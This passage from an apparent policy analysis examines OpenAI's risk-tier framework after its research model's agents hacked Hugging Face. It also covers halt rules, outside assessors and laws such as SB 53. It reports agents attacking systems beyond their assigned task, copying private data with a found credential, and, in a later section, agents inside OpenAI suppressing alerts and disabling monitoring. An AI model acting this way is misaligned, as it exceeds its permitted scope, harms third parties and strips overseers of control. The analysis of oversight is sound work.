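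The involvement of two models is a more serious complication, though mainly for judging Sol. One Sol agent reproduced an existing exploit and ran commands on a Hugging Face worker, but failed to get further. Others copied small amounts of private data, in one case using a credential from the message board. This shows that Sol could take part in a sophisticated attack led by another model, but it is weak evidence that Sol could have planned and completed such an attack itself.

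The objection is weaker for the research model, which supplied almost all of the agents and carried out the main chain of steps against Hugging Face. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the attack depended on Sol.

### Whether the framework covered a research prototype

OpenAI first described the research model as an "even more capable pre-release model" than Sol. A week later it clarified that the model was an internal prototype and that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved.

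The framework is largely about deployment, so a model that never reaches customers might seem to fall outside it. Only a small number of OpenAI staff used this model, so it probably did not count as a large-scale internal deployment either, and the duty to protect against misalignment at the High level might not have applied.

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI was training the research model in May and June and was measuring its cyber capability when the incident happened. The requirement would therefore have applied if the model had reached Critical, even if OpenAI had no plans to release it.

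OpenAI had also been working on models derived from the prototype, and it stopped that work when it shut the prototype down on 25 July. METR's remit did not cover whether the prototype could have influenced commercial models indirectly, for instance by generating their training data. The critics have good grounds for claiming that the framework's Critical rules could apply.

### OpenAI's answers

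When Nolan asked in July whether the models had met the Critical standard, OpenAI did not answer directly. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a thorough review and would publish a technical report. On 28 July, OpenAI said it would also take the results to its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee under the Preparedness Framework.

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", had been assessed at High, but it did not mention the research model. "Previous models" could include it, though not obviously, because it was a prototype that never had a system card.

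By 18 August OpenAI was publicly connecting the Critical tier only with Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The technical report, published eight days later, lists the Safety Advisory Group among the bodies responsible for reviewing the investigation, but it gives no tier for the research model and doesn't explain why.

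OpenAI encrypted the model and stopped using it, which removes much of the immediate danger. The model's tier would still have shown outsiders how OpenAI applies its threshold, which is what Wildeford had asked for, though OpenAI could argue that the question no longer mattered after the shutdown. The shutdown also makes the question harder to settle, because METR could not run the model and, according to OpenAI, neither could the company's own researchers.

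Sol's system card doesn't settle whether the intrusion showed Critical capability. According to the card, Sol could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. But OpenAI dated the card 9 July, two days before agents first ran commands at Hugging Face and 11 days before the company knew its models were responsible. A different model also did most of the hacking.

OpenAI reaffirmed Sol's rating after the incident, and Sol's limited role supports that decision. But OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the new evidence. In its first statement about the break-in, it had written that the "theoretical capabilities" the UK AI Security Institute measured in models such as Sol "do apply in real-world settings".

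### Why production safeguards don't settle the tier

OpenAI also argued that the safeguards it uses for customers, which were switched off for the test, would have caught the attack. In later experiments, it found that running the models with the instructions and software that customers get could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside their task by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the runs OpenAI checked.

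These results are relevant to how likely a model is to attack and to the risk for ordinary customers. The tier depends on capability, which the results don't measure, because a model that attacks a hundredth as often can still be just as effective when it does.

OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the models' ExploitGym work as unsafe. Because the assignment itself was to hack something, the classifiers would have blocked the legitimate test along with the attack, and OpenAI would have learned less about what the models could do.

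### Which condition the incident supports

The incident is better evidence that the model met the novel-attack condition than that it met the zero-day condition. The agents chose their own target and carried out a complete intrusion into a defended company without human help. The threshold doesn't require any particular success rate, so one such attack could be enough. It is unclear whether Hugging Face was "hardened" and whether the strategy was "novel", largely because OpenAI doesn't define these terms. For the zero-day condition, the critics would also have to show that the model could break many critical systems and exploit flaws of every severity, and the incident provides little evidence of either.

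The Hugging Face intrusion is more direct evidence of a whole attack than anything OpenAI published about Astra, but that evidence comes from a different model.

Calvin and Johnston were therefore right that the research model plausibly met the Critical threshold, but the public facts don't prove that it did. The case is stronger under the standard OpenAI applied to Astra on 7 August, which was whether it could rule Critical out. By then OpenAI had known for more than two weeks that the research model had used zero-days to break into another company without human direction. It is hard to see how OpenAI could have ruled out Critical for that model, and it has never publicly claimed to have done so.

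## Who decides, what must follow, and who can check

At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, people inside the company decide which risk tier a model belongs in. Outsiders can test the model and dispute the decision, but they don't take part in making it.

### Who makes the finding

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), which makes the decision. Under the 2025 framework, leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying.

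Leadership appoints the group's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and leadership can reappoint them, so a member who often recommends delays needs the people whose products would be delayed to renew their seat. A committee chosen this way can still give honest advice, and its members probably know the models better than any outsider, but it can't stop a release.

OpenAI's board of directors can reverse leadership's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can review them and demand reports. However, a classification can take effect without the committee's approval. In November 2026, OpenAI described this safeguard rather loosely, writing that its determinations at each stage of development "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee.

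The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. This matters for the research prototype that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. OpenAI promises to publish its findings only for "major deployments", so it had no clear duty to publish a tier for the prototype, which it never meant to release. However, its employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits for very sensitive information.

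Many safeguards depend on what the developer expects a model to be able to do before anyone has made a finding. Constantin reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI had also dissolved its preparedness team in July, which it described as streamlining.

Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sent the company's response plan to internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, once a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic's arrangement had the advantage of naming an officer who could be held to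 account, though that officer still worked for the company. Both companies have since revised their policies.

### Two readings of the halt rule

When a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards and security standards that would meet a Critical standard. This could mean that the halt ends once OpenAI has written the standard, or only once the model's safeguards meet it.

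The wording supports the first reading. Specifying a safeguard means describing it, and "would meet" suits a measure that has not yet been implemented. The cybersecurity entry also refers to "security controls standards", while the biology and self-improvement entries refer only to controls, though that difference may just be careless drafting.

The halt lasts at least until the standard exists, and after that work may continue only under adequate safeguards. The second condition comes from other parts of the framework, which require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. Under the first reading alone, a company could resume work as soon as it had written the standard, even if it had not fixed a leaky sandbox.

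This comes close to the second reading, except that OpenAI judges for itself what is sufficient, so it could resume before all the controls in its own standard were running.

OpenAI has publicly described the duty as stricter than it is in the framework's text. On 7 August, Axios reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, "as required by" the framework. At a briefing on 1 September, OpenAI's leaders said they had followed their procedure of halting development until they could implement suitable measures.

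Under either reading, it is unclear whether the duty begins when OpenAI can no longer rule out Critical or only when it has confirmed that level. It is also unclear what "further development" covers. It can't sensibly include all testing, since OpenAI needs tests to determine the model's tier, but it might include training a successor.

### Astra, date by date

The table compares OpenAI's handling of Astra with both readings, assuming that the duty began on 7 August.

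| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | If the standard must be written | If the standard must be met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet its new security controls | Complied only if those controls already amounted to a Critical standard | Complied if it is enough to apply the rule to each workload separately |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week training pause; kept its largest planned run on hold | Had apparently written the standard | Had not yet met it everywhere; many Astra workloads were still paused |
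| 28 August | Restarted the largest run under new requirements | Free to proceed | Free to proceed if that run met every requirement |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical; still held back some smaller runs | No halt needed | No halt needed for work under the new controls |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | A separate test applied: whether safeguards were sufficient for release | The same separate test applied |

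The two-week pause, which looks like the clearest case of a halt, may have had nothing to do with the Critical tier. OpenAI said it paused some training, including some of Astra's, to harden its infrastructure after the Hugging Face incident. It gave no dates. If the pause began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own models, it would have ended around 3 August, before the company had reached any conclusion about Astra.

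The measure of 7 August is more relevant. OpenAI paused only the activities that fell short of its stronger controls. Eleven days later, it had "defined and started implementing" the requirements, and it reported that some Astra training and evaluations met them while "a significant number" of workloads were still waiting.

OpenAI did not halt if halting means stopping all work on a model until everything around it meets the standard. If instead each workload must meet the standard before it can run, the company seems to have complied, at least by its own account. Applying the standard to each workload separately is reasonable for most risks, because training in a well-isolated cluster does not become more dangerous when another team has a weak sandbox. Theft is the exception, since a thief needs only one badly protected copy of the weights.

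OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it rated Astra Critical, so little work was left to stop by the time the formal duty to halt clearly applied. Nothing suggests that OpenAI deliberately delayed the finding, and the expert-led tests that supported it took time. But the framework sets no deadline for a finding, so a less careful developer could finish its work before classifying the model. Requiring the halt to start when a developer can no longer rule out Critical would prevent this.

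Outsiders also can't tell whether the requirements OpenAI introduced were strict enough for a Critical model. OpenAI's posts from August and September mention isolated test environments, restricted network access, encrypted weights and monitors that can interrupt the model, but they don't set out a Critical standard. The framework lists security controls only for High.

The public had very little time to object. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, published on 1 September, reported that OpenAI had declined to give a release date. OpenAI published its full safety evidence when it began the release two days later.

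OpenAI has also held models back without relying on the halt rule. In its November post, it said it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor model, as planned because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It did not attribute the delay to a tier.

### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical. It had also promised to review the document at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. That review did not have to produce a new version.

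On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. It also planned to involve outside organisations. Axios reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by the start of December, and it rated at least two models Critical in the meantime.

The November post gives the best idea of where the rewrite may be heading. OpenAI described three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next. The company has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and now tests how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

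If OpenAI writes these practices into the framework, the tier may matter less than it does now. Under the 2025 text, most duties begin when a model reaches High or Critical. A review at every stage would apply to a dangerous prototype even if nobody had classified it, which is the situation OpenAI faced in July. But the blog post only describes current practices, which OpenAI could drop more easily than a commitment in its framework.

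### Rewriting a threshold as models approach it

Critics of these frameworks say developers change the rules just as their models are about to trigger them, and some evidence supports this. Anthropic replaced its threshold for automated research after Claude Opus 4.6 came close to the old one. OpenAI reduced its obligations in two cases. It stopped tracking persuasion after its models rose to "medium", and when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to which its safeguards for High applied in cybersecurity, it announced that those safeguards were ambiguous.

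Developers reply that they wrote the early thresholds before they had seen models with the capabilities in question. OpenAI said in August that it first published its framework in December 2023, well before models approached the capabilities it describes. The reply is persuasive. Phrases such as "all severity levels" may have seemed clear when no model could build a working exploit, but they became hard to apply once one could, and keeping a bad threshold just for consistency would help nobody.

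A revision deserves more suspicion if it comes before the developer has classified a borderline model under the old wording. OpenAI did well by this standard with Astra. It announced the rewrite two weeks before its finding and could have raised the threshold in between, which might have kept Astra at High, but it applied the 2025 wording. Anthropic's new research threshold must have been reachable, since the company told investors in November that it had met the threshold.

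Developers could make it a rule to publish the tier under both the old and new wording for the first few models after they revise a tier's definition, and to explain any difference. This would take little extra work because they would already have most of the test results. It would also help readers tell whether a model got a lower tier because it was safer or because the definition was looser.

### What happens when rivals don't stop

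OpenAI's framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model with weaker ones. This clause could shorten a halt on a Critical model, because lower safeguard requirements would make the standard that ends the halt easier to write and to meet. The framework does not address this possibility. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it did not rely on the clause and justified the release only by the strength of the safeguards.

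OpenAI must still remain more protective than the rival, but this condition is weaker than it seems. If several developers adopted the same clause and a newcomer released a comparable model with almost no safeguards, each of the others could reduce its own safeguards to just above the newcomer's level, provided it judged that overall risk would not rise much. The judgement about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each developer makes it about its own product.

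In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. This is more candid than OpenAI's approach about what the company would probably do under pressure, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold Anthropic to.

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed down in 2026. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident. OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, and that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage. So a company may pause even when it has no duty to. But these pauses lasted weeks and came amid intense public concern, so they are weak evidence of what either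 company would do if adequate safeguards took a year to build.

OpenAI's November proposal for shared capability thresholds would replace guesses about rivals with a common measure of capability. It favours combining perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other evaluations. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but nobody else can verify them because they come from its internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

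### Testers from outside

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI seeks outside tests of a model's capabilities if it judges that the model warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". It has often done so. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) as outside testers. It had given assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the versions it was preparing to launch. Early access is especially useful for the Critical tier, because that tier imposes requirements before a model is finished.

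Government testers are probably the strongest outside check on a capability finding. They run their own tests, and some have access to classified knowledge that companies lack. For example, the UK institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol independently supported OpenAI's view that the model was below Critical. But government testers don't assign the tier, and OpenAI can release a model that they would have rated higher.

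In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Their tasks and terms differ. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site at OpenAI and review its internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, which may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. METR's work will be narrower than the alignment assessment it proposed in October.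 Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

The critics' main complaint is about access to employees. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

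Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the four evaluators good choices but argued that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and does not mention the pledge.

That criticism seems right, because an assessor who can't speak freely to staff will have trouble finding out which tests the company chose not to run. The restrictions are less damaging to a narrow task such as Transluce's, where the assessors mostly need the tests and their results.

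OpenAI describes the assessments as covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, all of which affect the remaining risk from a model. The assessments could reveal that a safeguard doesn't work. But none of the four assessors has announced that it will check whether OpenAI put a model in the right tier or set a strict enough Critical standard. To check either, an assessor would have to see the Capabilities Report and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning.

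### Laws that hold developers to their own documents

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can move a threshold only if it discloses the change. Developers must also give the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries could cover a prototype the public never hears about.

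The law does not require an outside audit, and it gives companies an incentive to write vague commitments. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise to halt "until we have specified" a standard than a promise to halt until an auditor has confirmed 10 named controls.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, but its halt rule is in a separate Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says may use different definitions and may go beyond what the law requires. If only the governance framework counts as the published framework under SB 53, California might be unable to enforce the halt rule directly. It could still act if OpenAI made misleading statements about following the rule.

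Keeping two documents has a reasonable purpose, since a company may be more willing to experiment with ambitious rules if a drafting error can't lead to a fine. But the company's most important promise about Critical models may then have the least legal force.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect. Illinois SB 315 would go further by requiring outside audits. An auditor could fairly easily check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and sent the results to the right committee. Deciding whether a target was "hardened" or a safeguard "sufficient" would be much harder, because the developer's text doesn't define those words.

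In the EU, developers that sign the Code of Practice send their frameworks and their reports on individual models to the European Commission's AI Office. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may therefore be the outside body best placed to question a classification, though mainly for models on the European market.

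### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for putting a model in the wrong tier. The closest case is a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He said there were 80 known incidents. The complaint, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

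These claims are about safeguards, security controls and what OpenAI told the public. As reported, they do not depend on SB 53 or on whether the research model was Critical. That may be a sensible choice by the state, because a claim based on the tier would require Bonta to persuade a judge of what "novel" and "many" mean. He can argue that a test environment was unsafe whatever the model's tier.

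OpenAI's classifications could still become relevant because California says the company's safety promises were deceptive. A judge might want to know what OpenAI believed its models could do when it made those promises. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own disclosure, in October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If they could, one of the main safeguards OpenAI relies on for its most capable models was not working as intended.

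OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes this, alleging that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers unlawful.
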